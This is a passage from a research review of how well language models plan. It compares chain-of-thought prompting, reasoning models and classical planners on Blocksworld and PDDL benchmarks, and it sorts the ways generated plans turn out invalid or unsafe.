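Stechly and colleagues took their results as evidence that models don't learn general procedures from chain-of-thought prompts. On this view, the models match patterns in the examples, which works only when the new problem closely resembles them. Another explanation is that the models of 2023 and 2024 were too weak to use the prompts.

The bare instruction to think step by step contains no procedure, so a model can't learn one from it. At most, it can prompt the model to use a procedure it already has. Only the experiments with worked examples test whether a model can learn a new one.

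The fall in accuracy on taller stacks is the strongest evidence that the models did not learn a general procedure, because a model that had learned one should be able to keep applying it. The letter task also suggests this. On long lists of words, accuracy with worked examples fell to the level of direct prompting, but the answers still looked more like the correct one. They contained the right letters in the wrong order or number, as if the model had learned the style of the answer but not the method. Errors in individual steps don't seem to explain the failures, at least in arithmetic, where the models got every single-step problem right.

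Bohnet and colleagues disputed this conclusion and reported that plans do generalise. With 70 solved problems of three to seven blocks in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 46.3% of new problems of that size and 36.3% of problems with eight or nine blocks. Training worked much better than prompting. After training on optimal plans for three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.0 S, a smaller model, solved 96.3% of new problems of that size and 81.6% of those with eight or nine blocks. What it learned carried over less reliably to much larger problems. It solved only 34.2% of problems with eight to twenty blocks, compared with 67% when trained on problems of that size. The examples were plans without reasoning, so the study doesn't test the step-by-step instruction.

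Some evidence suggests that the models' weakness was the problem. GPT-3.5-Turbo could hardly produce a valid itinerary with any prompt, and in 2022 Kojima and colleagues found that small models gained little even on arithmetic. In the 2026 tests, the step-by-step instruction widened the gap between the stronger and weaker model from each company. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 45 to 50 points, and Flash's lead over Flash-Lite grew from 20 to 40.

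But weakness doesn't explain the stacking results well. GPT-4 went from under 5% to 59.3% once the prompt showed the method, so it could write many of these plans. GPT-4-Turbo was much better than GPT-4 with the direct prompt, yet it gained only two points from the instruction and did worse than GPT-4 with the stacking prompt. A model's starting score doesn't predict its gain either. Flash-Lite solved twice as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini with direct prompting, but only GPT-4o-mini improved.

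Step-by-step reasoning may help with some parts of planning more than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested models on eight kinds of question about planning tasks. Judgments about whether an action is possible and what it would change improved with larger models and step-by-step reasoning. There was little improvement in judging whether a goal can be reached at all, or which facts must become true along the way in every valid plan. The step-by-step condition also included worked examples and switched on the models' built-in thinking mode, so it did not test the instruction alone. Still, the pattern would explain why reasoning can make individual actions more accurate without producing a complete plan.

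Running the 261 stacking problems on a series of newer models not trained to reason would test the two explanations directly. If the older models' weakness was the problem, the step-by-step instruction should help more as the models improve, and it should still help on stacks of twenty blocks.

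## Does the baseline still matter with models trained to reason?

Most of the models in those comparisons reasoned only as much as the prompt led them to. Developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for one. The simple prompt still matters as a baseline, and it has become much harder to beat. With a single prompt per task, one 2026 model solved about as many difficult planning tasks as the best classical planners. The words "Let's think step by step" probably contribute little to such results.

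### What the instruction adds when the model reasons anyway

OpenAI trained o1, its 2024 reasoning model, with reinforcement learning to try out strategies and catch its own mistakes before answering. Long reasoning has since become a standard setting. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews current models, the strongest open models reason by default, and OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that runs from none to max. Such settings can make a large difference. For example, Qwen3 4B, a small model, scored 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with reasoning on and 41.7 with it off.

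The term "zero-shot" therefore still describes the prompt but is no longer a good guide to how much reasoning to expect. It was a fair guide with a model like GPT-4, which usually wrote little that the prompt had not asked for. Two zero-shot results can now differ by tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the model and its settings, even with the same prompt.

Direct prompting has the same problem. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, told each model to "Provide only the plan". Gemini 3.1 Pro still reasoned at length and reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on some tasks. A test that added the trigger sentence to such a prompt would compare one long chain of thought with another.

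The main planning studies don't measure what the trigger sentence adds to reasoning models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left these models out because they already do internally part of what the prompts are meant to draw out, and Corrêa and colleagues used a single prompt. Studies that pushed reasoning models to think for longer offer some indirect evidence. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), prompts such as "Wait" and "Think more" improved results at first and then made them worse. The proposed explanation is that longer thinking makes a model's answers more varied, which helps only up to a point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that extra reasoning helps less and less and eventually hurts, sooner on easy problems than on hard ones, and that models sometimes abandon correct answers. Neither study tested the trigger sentence, which is a much weaker push to think longer.

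OpenAI advised users to keep o1 prompts "simple and direct". Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) mention this advice in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* while explaining why o1-preview did not always follow their formatting instructions, so the advice is little evidence about step-by-step prompting in particular. It is reasonable to expect step-by-step prompting to have a small effect on planning in these models, but that expectation is based on how they work, and a paired test like the one on GPT-4o could still show otherwise.

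### The first reasoning models on small problems

Since 2022, researchers have tested successive models on PlanBench's 600 small Blocksworld problems, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. Valmeekam and colleagues tried the problems on o1-preview and o1-mini within a week of the models' release. They also tested both models on Mystery Blocksworld, an obfuscated version that keeps the same logic but replaces the meaningful names with other words. The table gives zero-shot success rates and the cost of running 100 problems.

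| Model | Blocksworld (%) | Mystery Blocksworld (%) | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0 | 0.2 | $1.80 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0 | $0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 0 | $0.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3 | 0 | $1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.7 | 0.8 | not given |
| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 | $3.69 |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | $42.12 |

The change is clearest on the obfuscated problems. Ordinary models almost never solved one, even when they solved most of the plain versions, while o1-preview solved over half. When the researchers replaced the names with random strings, in case the older wording had leaked into the training data, o1-preview still solved 37.3%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of 200 ordinary problems and 52% of obfuscated ones.

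On 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions, o1-preview's success rate fell to 23.6%, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 actions. At the prices in the table, each solved Blocksworld problem cost about 43 cents with o1-preview and about 2 cents with GPT-4o. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

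Worked examples did not reliably help. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.7% of the plain problems without an example and 47.3% with one. On Mystery Blocksworld, o1-preview dropped from 52.8% to 41.6% when the prompt included an example. A zero-shot prompt, which uses fewer tokens, can therefore be the stronger baseline.

Reasoning models from other developers also did better than ordinary ones. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) scored models on how well their plans executed. The reasoning models Llama DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking scored 55.9% and 51.1%, while Gemini 2 Flash scored 22.8% and Llama 405B Instruct scored 13.9%.

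### Level with classical planners on hard problems

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test in a study they revised in 2026 to include newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 actions. Each model had one attempt per task, and they checked the plans with VAL. For comparison, they also ran LAMA, which NL2Plan uses, and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

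| Solver | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Obfuscated tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The names in a task mean nothing to a classical planner, so obfuscation leaves the planners' results unchanged.

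GPT-5 solved ten times as many standard tasks as GPT-4.1. Corrêa and colleagues think its training for reasoning is the likely cause. That fits the results for o1, although OpenAI may have changed other things between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

The prompt contained the PDDL domain and task, two solved examples from other domains (Gripper and Logistics) and a checklist that included a reminder of what makes a plan valid. By the usual definitions this is few-shot direct prompting, not plain zero-shot chain of thought. The examples mostly show the format, since they come from different domains. The PDDL helps more because it states every precondition and effect exactly, whereas GPT-4 had to infer them in the NL2Plan comparison.

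Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is too small to show that it is the better planner. The totals hide big differences between domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting floors) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
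| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (package delivery) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini won four domains and Scorpion Maidu won the other four. From these counts, Gemini must have solved at least 45 tasks that the planner failed, and the planner at least 34 that Gemini failed. Those minimums make the lead look as convincing as possible, but the McNemar test still gives a p-value of about 0.26. A different choice of domains could easily have reversed the order. Two competition winners and a language model finished within 18 tasks of one another, which is remarkable given that GPT-3.5 solved none.

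The obfuscated tasks scramble every name to test whether a model depends on familiar words. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes and DeepSeek-R1 about 40%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost under 6%. In its reasoning traces, Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. It never identified the other four domains, where it solved only seven fewer tasks than with ordinary names, so recognising the domain can't explain most of its success. Each model had a single attempt, so chance also affects the comparison. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with ordinary ones.

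In its Blocksworld traces, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had to spell out this "universal algorithm" for GPT-4, but Gemini used it without an example from the domain. The frontier models produced several valid plans of more than 200 actions, and GPT-5's longest had 1,729.

### Why another study reports much lower scores

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, reach a far less favourable conclusion. They have since tested newer models, generating the plans between June and September 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 produced valid plans 54% of the time, GPT 6 Sol 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%. Gemini had solved 68% of the generally much harder tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, but the two studies differ in several ways.

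| | Corrêa and colleagues | Armony and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | PDDL, two examples from other domains and a checklist | Three kinds of English prompt and one PDDL prompt |
| Tasks | 360 new tasks in eight domains | 500 tasks in four domains, with optimal plans averaging 9.47 actions |
| Token limits | The provider's default | Extra limits for open models with one kind of prompt |
| Unusable outputs | Count as failures | Left out: 5,479 of 16,000 |

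The token limits can't explain Gemini's lower score, because Armony and colleagues applied them (4,096 tokens for thinking and 1,024 for the answer) only to open models given the chain-of-thought prompt. Excluding unusable outputs should normally raise a success rate, since most of them would otherwise count as failures. It could lower the rate only if many of the excluded outputs contained valid plans that the parser could not read.

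Prompt format makes a much bigger difference. These are Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rates in per cent. The "state tracking" prompt is the study's version of chain of thought.

| Problem set | English, zero-shot | English, one-shot | English, state tracking | PDDL, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, three blocks | 38 | 34 | 100 | 28 |
| Blocksworld, more blocks | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Elevator | 0 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
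| Logistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Satellite | 0 | 15 | 25 | 99 |

With PDDL, the format that Corrêa and colleagues used, Gemini solved nearly every task in four of the five sets. The two studies largely agree when the format is the same. Most of the gap between them comes from averaging the PDDL results with the English ones.

The low English scores are harder to explain. They may come from a fault in some of the prompts or in the program that reads the plans, though Armony and colleagues don't test this. In 2024, o1-preview solved nearly all of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems from a zero-shot English prompt. Armony and colleagues took their Blocksworld prompts from PlanBench, yet three much newer models solved none of the larger problems zero-shot. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 solved every three-block problem with the same kind of prompt. On the larger problems with a one-shot English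 prompt, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro also have exactly the same published averages on every measure, including 12.85 corrections needed per plan. Models from three companies are unlikely to fail so identically, but their averages could match if all three correctly solved problems that differed from the ones used for scoring.

Gemini's results on three blocks look odd for a different reason. With the English one-shot prompt, its plans matched the reference plan action for action as far as they went, but needed an average of 2.72 corrections. The plans seem to have stopped early, either because Gemini left them unfinished or because part of the text was lost afterwards, and reading the raw outputs would show which.

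These doubts also limit what the study can show about chain of thought. The state-tracking prompt appears to raise Gemini's score on the larger Blocksworld problems from 0 to 100%. But on Elevator, GPT 6 Sol's score falls from 100% with the one-shot prompt to 0% with state tracking, even though all its actions were executable. Such large swings in opposite directions look more like formatting problems than an effect of reasoning. The state-tracking prompt also differs from the trigger sentence, because PlanBench's version includes an annotated example.

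### Plans without a formal model

Success on PDDL tasks doesn't carry over to every kind of planning. *MA-Bench* (2026) tested operational planning with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.3. A judge compared each plan with a checklist, rather than a plan validator checking it. The models failed 53.7% of the required items. The failure rate ranged from 41.9% for items classed as stated to 66.6% for items the models had to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions and under 1% were incorrect statements. Omitting a required item is a different weakness from choosing an illegal action in Blocksworld. A PDDL goal lists everything a plan must achieve, whereas in operational planning the model must also decide what the plan should cover.

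*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar difficulty with more than 30 types of everyday task, such as rostering staff and coordinating an emergency response. (Despite its name, this test is unrelated to PlanBench.) Even the strongest models tested often failed to satisfy all the constraints at once. The problems are hard partly by design, because the system that generates them makes a harder version whenever a model solves one completely. The scores show that the models still have limits, but they don't measure how often the models would fail on typical requests.

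### A fair simple baseline in 2026

For a new planning system built on a reasoning model, the natural baseline is one call to that model at a stated effort setting. If the system starts from PDDL, the prompt that Corrêa and colleagues used is a good template because it has already produced strong results. If the system starts from English, the baseline should too, but the Armony results are a reason to be careful with English prompts. When a leading model scores zero, the cause is more likely a broken prompt or parser than an inability to stack five blocks, and running the same tasks in PDDL is a quick way to check.

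The trigger sentence adds only a few words to the prompt. On a model whose reasoning can be turned off, researchers could run the baseline with and without the sentence, both with reasoning on and with it off. The comparison would show how much the model's own reasoning has replaced the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting.

Papers should report the reasoning effort setting because it affects both the score and the price. Providers bill reasoning tokens as output, so a prompt of a few hundred words can be expensive even when the visible answer is short. A low setting can make the baseline unfairly weak, much as a poor prompt did for Gemma 4 in the PDDLCoder study. The highest setting isn't necessarily the fairest, since there is evidence that extra reasoning can make results worse. Testing two or three settings and publishing the success rate and token count for each would deal with both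 problems.

Reasoning models also make it easier to compare methods at equal token budgets, because they can use a bigger budget within a single call. With GPT-4, there was no simple way to use as many tokens on one prompt as NL2Plan used across its many calls. If a system uses 200,000 tokens per task, its designers should show that it beats the same model given a comparable thinking budget.

Where a PDDL description exists, the comparison should also include a classical planner. Katz and colleagues object that generating a plan in one go is inherently unsound and incomplete, because the plan may be invalid and the model may miss a plan that exists. A validator can reject invalid plans but can't supply the missing ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved, and Scorpion Maidu, with its 30-minute limit, left 126. They differ far more in the computation they need. The planners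 ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time even when they solve as many tasks. Matching a classical planner is therefore a poor reason to replace it. The simple prompt is most useful as a baseline for tasks that nobody has yet written in PDDL, where the alternative is a system that has to build the formal model first.

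## In what ways are the plans invalid?

A success rate counts all invalid plans the same, whether they break a rule at the first action or run to the end and deliver every package except one. Knowing which failures are common is useful because they need different remedies. For example, a forgotten step is easy to add, but a plan that depends on an unavailable tool needs rethinking.

Bohnet and colleagues sorted failures into three groups: breaking one of the domain's constraints, not reaching the goal, and using an action the domain doesn't contain. The table below adds a row for invented objects and properties, because a plan that relies on them usually needs a different route to the goal. It also adds a row for plans for impossible tasks, because no change could make them valid.

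| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Unmet precondition | Moving a block that has another block on top of it |
| Action the domain does not allow | Lifting a whole stack of blocks at once |
| Invented object or property | Fetching a jack that isn't there |
| Plan that runs but misses the goal | Stacking C on A and stopping, when the goal also needs A on B |
| Plan for an impossible task | Any plan for a tower in which every block sits on another block |

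### GPT-4's flawed plans

The first three examples come from the NL2Plan study, in which 11 of GPT-4's 15 zero-shot chain-of-thought plans failed and two more were questionable. Gestrin and colleagues name one flaw in each example. The last column below gives the type of each flaw.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, medium | Moves a stack of blocks | Action not allowed |
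| Blocksworld, hard | Moves a lower block | Unmet precondition |
| Tyreworld, easy | Loosens a nut that is already loose | Questionable |
| Tyreworld, hard | Fetches a non-existent jack | Invented object |
| Household, easy | Places a mug on a closed cabinet | Questionable |
| Household, medium | Opens a container inside the fridge | Unmet precondition |
| Household, hard | Picks up a pizza that the robot can't pick up | Invented property |
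| ISR, all three | Swaps in a node illegally | Unmet precondition |
| ISR Assisted, all three | Adds a node illegally | Unmet precondition |

The two Blocksworld failures look alike but need different repairs. The plan that moves a lower block only has to remove the blocks on top of it first, because moving a single block is allowed. No action ever lifts two blocks, so the arm has to move a stack one block at a time, which reverses the order of the blocks unless it sets some of them on the table first.

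In the medium Household task, the robot has to take a potato out of a closed lunch box in the fridge, put it on a plate on the dining table, and close the fridge. GPT-4's plan was to go to the fridge, open the lunch box there, pick up the potato, carry it to the table, put it on the plate, go back and close the fridge. This plan is invalid, although most people would do the same. The domain description says that the robot should handle small items on furniture with a flat surface, so it has to take the lunch box out before opening it. The shortest valid plan has eight actions, one more than GPT-4's.

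The graph puzzle ISR, in which no swap may leave two neighbours in the set, accounts for six of the 11 failures. GPT-4 tended to replace the starting points in order without checking whether each swap would break this rule. For example, suppose four points in a row are numbered 1 to 4, and the set has to change from {1, 3} to {2, 4}. Replacing 1 with 2 first is illegal because 2 and 3 are neighbours. The legal order is to replace 3 with 4, which gives {1, 4}, and then 1 with 2.

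In the hard Tyreworld task, GPT-4 planned to fetch a jack, although the task had none. The error is perhaps understandable, because the general description of the domain mentions fetching a wrench, a jack and a pump from the boot of the car.

In a less obvious case, the robot has to heat the pizza in a pan, and GPT-4's plan picks the pizza up even though the list of facts includes "pizza_1 is not pickupable". Formally this is another unmet precondition, but the robot can't fix it with an earlier action, as it could by clearing a covered block. Since the task has a 12-action solution, there must be another way to get the pizza into the pan. The plan may also have gone wrong earlier, because it opens the pizza box without first taking the box to a flat surface, so a single error label can miss other errors in the same plan.

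### Why two plans were only questionable

Whether the two questionable plans work depends on the robot. In the easy Tyreworld task, GPT-4's plan included loosening a nut that was already loose, which wastes a step but does no harm.

In the easy Household task, the robot has to turn a lamp on and a humidifier off. It starts beside a closed cabinet with a mug in its only gripper, and under the rules it shouldn't hold irrelevant objects while it works. GPT-4's plan was to put the mug on the cabinet, go to the side table and operate both devices. This works only if a mug can stand on top of a closed cabinet, which the description doesn't specify. NL2Plan's plan avoided the problem by having the robot carry the mug to the side table and put it down there.

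A validator classifies a plan as valid or invalid, never as "questionable", and the result can depend on how someone modelled the domain. For example, VAL will reject the Tyreworld plan if the PDDL file requires a nut to be tight before the robot can loosen it, but will accept the step if the file omits that condition.

### Invented actions and objects are rare when the prompt lists the real ones

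GPT-4 had to work out the available actions from a few sentences of English, which probably made it more likely to invent some. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave their models a full list of objects and actions. They classed only 1.3% of plans for solvable tasks as malformed, meaning that the plan named an object that didn't exist or couldn't be parsed. Bohnet and colleagues, who put solved examples in the prompt, found no actions from outside the domain in either Blocksworld or Logistics. Such actions did appear in Logistics after they trained a model on plans.

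Some prompts forbid invented objects and actions. In their simple baseline prompt, Laule and colleagues tell the model that there are no other objects in the domain and that it may use only the listed actions. They didn't test how much this warning helps, but it is easy to include.

### Plans that run but miss the goal

None of the flaws that Gestrin and colleagues list is simply a failure to reach the goal. This kind of failure was also rare when Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used the standard zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. Their four models wrote 160 plans for solvable tasks, and 84 failed. Of these, 78 contained an illegal action or were malformed, and six were executable but missed the goal. The other 76 plans were valid, which is 93% of the 82 executable plans. Checking only whether each plan could run would therefore have given the right verdict on 154 of the 160.

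That shortcut would have worked badly in Satellite, one of the domains Armony and colleagues tested in the 2026 version of their study, because a plan there can follow every rule and still leave out a required image.

| Prompt (Satellite domain) | Executable plans (%) | Valid plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English, zero-shot | 51 | 3 |
| English, one-shot | 44 | 10 |
| English, state tracking | 96 | 17 |
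| PDDL, one-shot | 65 | 57 |

With the state-tracking prompt, nearly every plan could run, but fewer than one in five of those plans reached the goal. Because this prompt includes an annotated example, the result doesn't show what the bare instruction to think step by step would do.

The rows also come from different sets of models. The study tested eight models, but its detailed results contain no state-tracking plans for Satellite from the four small open ones (two Gemma and two Qwen), which made many errors with the other prompts. The 96% therefore comes mainly from stronger models. Comparing each strong model with itself across prompts is fairer. In this table, "share that runs" is the average proportion of a plan's actions that come before the first illegal one.

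| Model (Satellite domain) | Share that runs, zero-shot (%) | Share that runs, state tracking (%) | Valid, zero-shot (%) | Valid, state tracking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 96 | 0 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT 6 Sol | 97 | 97 | 10 | 11 |

With state tracking, the actions of Claude and Gemini were legal far more often, but it made almost no difference to GPT 6 Sol, whose actions were nearly all legal already. Yet none of the three models reached the goal in much more than a quarter of the tasks. With the PDDL prompt, their success rates were between 81% and 100%, so the suspected faults in the English prompts or the parser may explain part of the gap.

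The gap between executable and valid plans also depends on the domain. Over all models and prompts, 34% of plans for the larger Blocksworld problems were executable and 30% were valid. In Elevator, 71% were executable and 47% were valid, and with zero-shot English prompts alone the figures were 82% and 2%. This is probably because a careless move in Blocksworld is usually illegal, while an elevator can keep moving up and down without breaking a rule. Executability is much weaker evidence that a plan is valid in a domain where most actions are nearly always possible.

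### How early the plans go wrong

Armony and colleagues also measured how far each plan gets before its first illegal action. They excluded 5,479 of the 16,000 expected plans as unusable. The remaining plans ran for an average of 3.55 actions, while the optimal plans averaged 9.47. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule at the first action.

One of their examples has three blocks. C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The shortest valid plan is to pick up B and stack it on C. Gemma 4 26B wrote this instead:

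1. Pick up C.
2. Stack C on A.
3. Stack B on C.
4. Stack A on B.

The first action fails because "pick up" works only on blocks that are on the table. The right action for taking C off A is "unstack". The plan would still be invalid with that correction, because the third action stacks B, which hasn't been picked up.

The plans seem to fall into two groups, those that are right all the way through and those that are wrong almost from the beginning. We would expect some clustering of errors at the start, since the count stops at the first error, but the clustering here is stronger than a low error rate would produce. If every action in a ten-action plan had a 10% chance of being illegal, about 65% of the plans would contain an error, and the first action would be wrong in about 15% of those. The real share is far higher. If 58% of all actions were illegal, hardly any nine-action plans would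 be valid, but the published percentages imply that about a third of the plans were.

The suspected faults in the English prompts may have made the second group larger. On Logistics and the larger Blocksworld problems, plans from the zero-shot and one-shot English prompts failed almost immediately, with only 1% or 2% of their actions running on average.

The PDDL results are less suspect, and they also show early failures. With that prompt, 68% of plans were fully executable, and the average share of a plan that could run was 73%, so the plans that broke a rule got only about a sixth of the way through on average. Bohnet and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024 when they trained a model on small Blocksworld problems and tested it on larger ones. Most of its rule violations came in the early steps.

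An early error doesn't necessarily make the whole plan bad, so Armony and colleagues tried some simple repairs. They rotated the order of the actions, swapped object names consistently throughout the plan, and kept only the parts that matched a plan from a classical planner. Swapping names would fix a plan that was correct except for two mixed-up names. The table shows the relative increase in success rate from these repairs on three-block problems and Logistics.

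| Actions in the optimal plan | Models from 2025 (%) | Models from 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.6 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Invalid plans from the newer models were less often near misses of this kind, but this may not be a general trend because the two groups contain different mixtures of large and small models.

The study also reports that 60.46% of plans made no progress towards the goal. This figure is less informative because it measures progress along one reference plan, and a task can have many solutions. For example, GPT 6 Sol's PDDL plans for Satellite were all valid, but they advanced by an average of only 0.39 steps by this measure.

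### Plans for impossible tasks

Sometimes the right answer is that no plan exists. Suppose three blocks are on the table and the goal is to have A on B, B on C and C on A. This is impossible because every block would have to rest on another, leaving none on the table. A model might still answer with a plan: pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B. All four actions are legal and two of the three conditions hold at the end, but C is at the bottom of the tower, so it can't also be on A.

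In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether o1-preview would notice that a problem was unsolvable. They took 100 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and made each goal unreachable by adding one more condition about which block should be on which. They gave the model the full PDDL description to stop it from reinterpreting the goal, for example by counting A as "on" B when C was between them. They also tested an obfuscated version with random names, using a prompt with one solved example.

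| o1-preview's answer to an impossible task | Blocksworld (%) | Obfuscated Blocksworld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No plan exists | 27 | 16 |
| An empty plan, without explanation | 19 | 5 |
| A full plan | 54 | 79 |

Valmeekam and colleagues counted the empty plans as wrong, because an empty plan is correct only if the goal already holds at the start.

The 27% rate was still an improvement, since earlier models had almost never identified an impossible task. On the ordinary problems, o1-preview's warnings were also trustworthy, because it never labelled a solvable task impossible. On the obfuscated problems, it did so 11.5% of the time. It was only about 1.4 times as likely to label an impossible task impossible as it was a solvable one, so the warning was nearly useless on those problems.

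The newer figures from Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues are lower, but they come from models without built-in reasoning. The study included ten impossible tasks, such as building a circular tower and delivering to a city whose only truck was missing. The prompts allowed the model to answer "UNSOLVABLE", but the models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), counting all prompting methods and the tests in which the model acted step by step in a simulator.

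With zero-shot chain of thought, GPT-4o recognised three of the ten tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash two, GPT-4o-mini one and Flash-Lite none. That makes six out of 40, compared with two for direct prompting. The difference is too small to show that reasoning first helps. The successes were also concentrated on very few tasks. Of the 22 correct answers that the models gave without the simulator, 13 were for one Gripper task in which the robot could never pick up a ball.

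When the models misjudged whether a task was solvable, they almost always offered a plan for an impossible one. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, they wrongly gave up only once. A plan from one of these models is therefore very weak evidence that the task can be done. Neither study tested the reasoning models of 2026, which may well do better. Adding a few impossible tasks to a planning test would show whether they do, and a classical planner can confirm that small tasks like these have no solution.

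### Valid plans can still be dangerous

A plan can also pass every check and still be unsafe. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but only the drawer keeps it away from the child.

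They built a set of 12,279 robot tasks with dangers like this one. The PDDL description given to the model leaves out the dangers, so the model has to infer them from the situation. A second, hidden version of the task specifies when an action is dangerous. Putting a knife on a table, for instance, counts as dangerous only if a child is near the table. A validator checks each plan against both versions.

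Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner of the 23 models tested on the 1,044 tasks in the hard set. It failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but its plan was dangerous more than 28% of the time. An ordinary validator would have accepted those dangerous plans, because it detects a danger only if someone has written that danger into the domain or the goal.

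## Why can the reasoning look sound when the plan is invalid?

An invalid plan often comes with reasoning that reads well. GPT-4's plan for the potato in the fridge broke the rules of the task, but most people would have done the same. There are four main explanations: the prompt doesn't make the model keep track of the state, the model may rely on an everyday picture of the domain, small errors multiply over a long plan, and the written reasoning may not be what produces the plan. More than one can be true, and each fits some failures better than others.

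### The prompt does not ask for the state

"Let's think step by step" is an instruction to reason, but it doesn't specify what to write down. To verify that an action is legal, the model has to work out the current state and compare it with each of the action's preconditions. It can skip both steps and still produce fluent text.

The invented chain of thought below shows how this can happen. At the start, C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have A on B.

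| Invented chain of thought | Actual state |
|---|---|
| "A has to go onto B, so I need to move A." | C on A; A and B on the table; hand empty |
| "C is sitting on A, so I unstack C first." | Hand holds C; A and B on the table, both clear |
| "A is now clear, so I can pick it up." | Illegal, because the hand still holds C |
| "B is clear too, so I stack A on B, and the goal is met." | Never reached |

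The third sentence correctly states that A is clear, which is one precondition for picking it up. But the hand must also be empty, and the plan omits the action of putting C down. A reader can easily imagine that action without noticing that it is missing.

Training may make this smoothness more likely. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, point out that step-by-step training examples usually contain only the successful path, without the failed attempts. They trained small models on failed attempts as well. A checker marked where each attempt went wrong, and the models learned to return to the last point from which a solution was still possible. On Blocksworld, this raised the success rate by 13 percentage points over training on correct solutions alone. The gain was 72.7 points on a graph puzzle in which a legal move can lead to a dead end several moves later.

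Poor state tracking is probably not the whole problem, because showing a model how to track state does not reliably help. Two of the three models that Stechly and colleagues tested did worse with the "progression proof" prompt, which demonstrates state tracking, than with the bare step-by-step instruction. State tracking seems to help more when a model checks a plan it has already written.

### An everyday picture of the domain

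A language model can also reason carefully from the wrong rules. Gestrin and colleagues attributed most of GPT-4's failures with the zero-shot prompt to a faulty model of the domain. GPT-4 planned as if the robot could lift a whole stack of blocks or open a lunch box inside the fridge. Such reasoning can be consistent throughout and match how most readers expect a kitchen to work, but the plan is invalid because the task's rules are stricter.

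NL2Plan used the same GPT-4 and often got the same actions right, so Gestrin and colleagues conjectured that GPT-4 judges actions better one at a time. When planning, GPT-4 has to work out both what each action requires and how to reach the goal. NL2Plan separates these two tasks.

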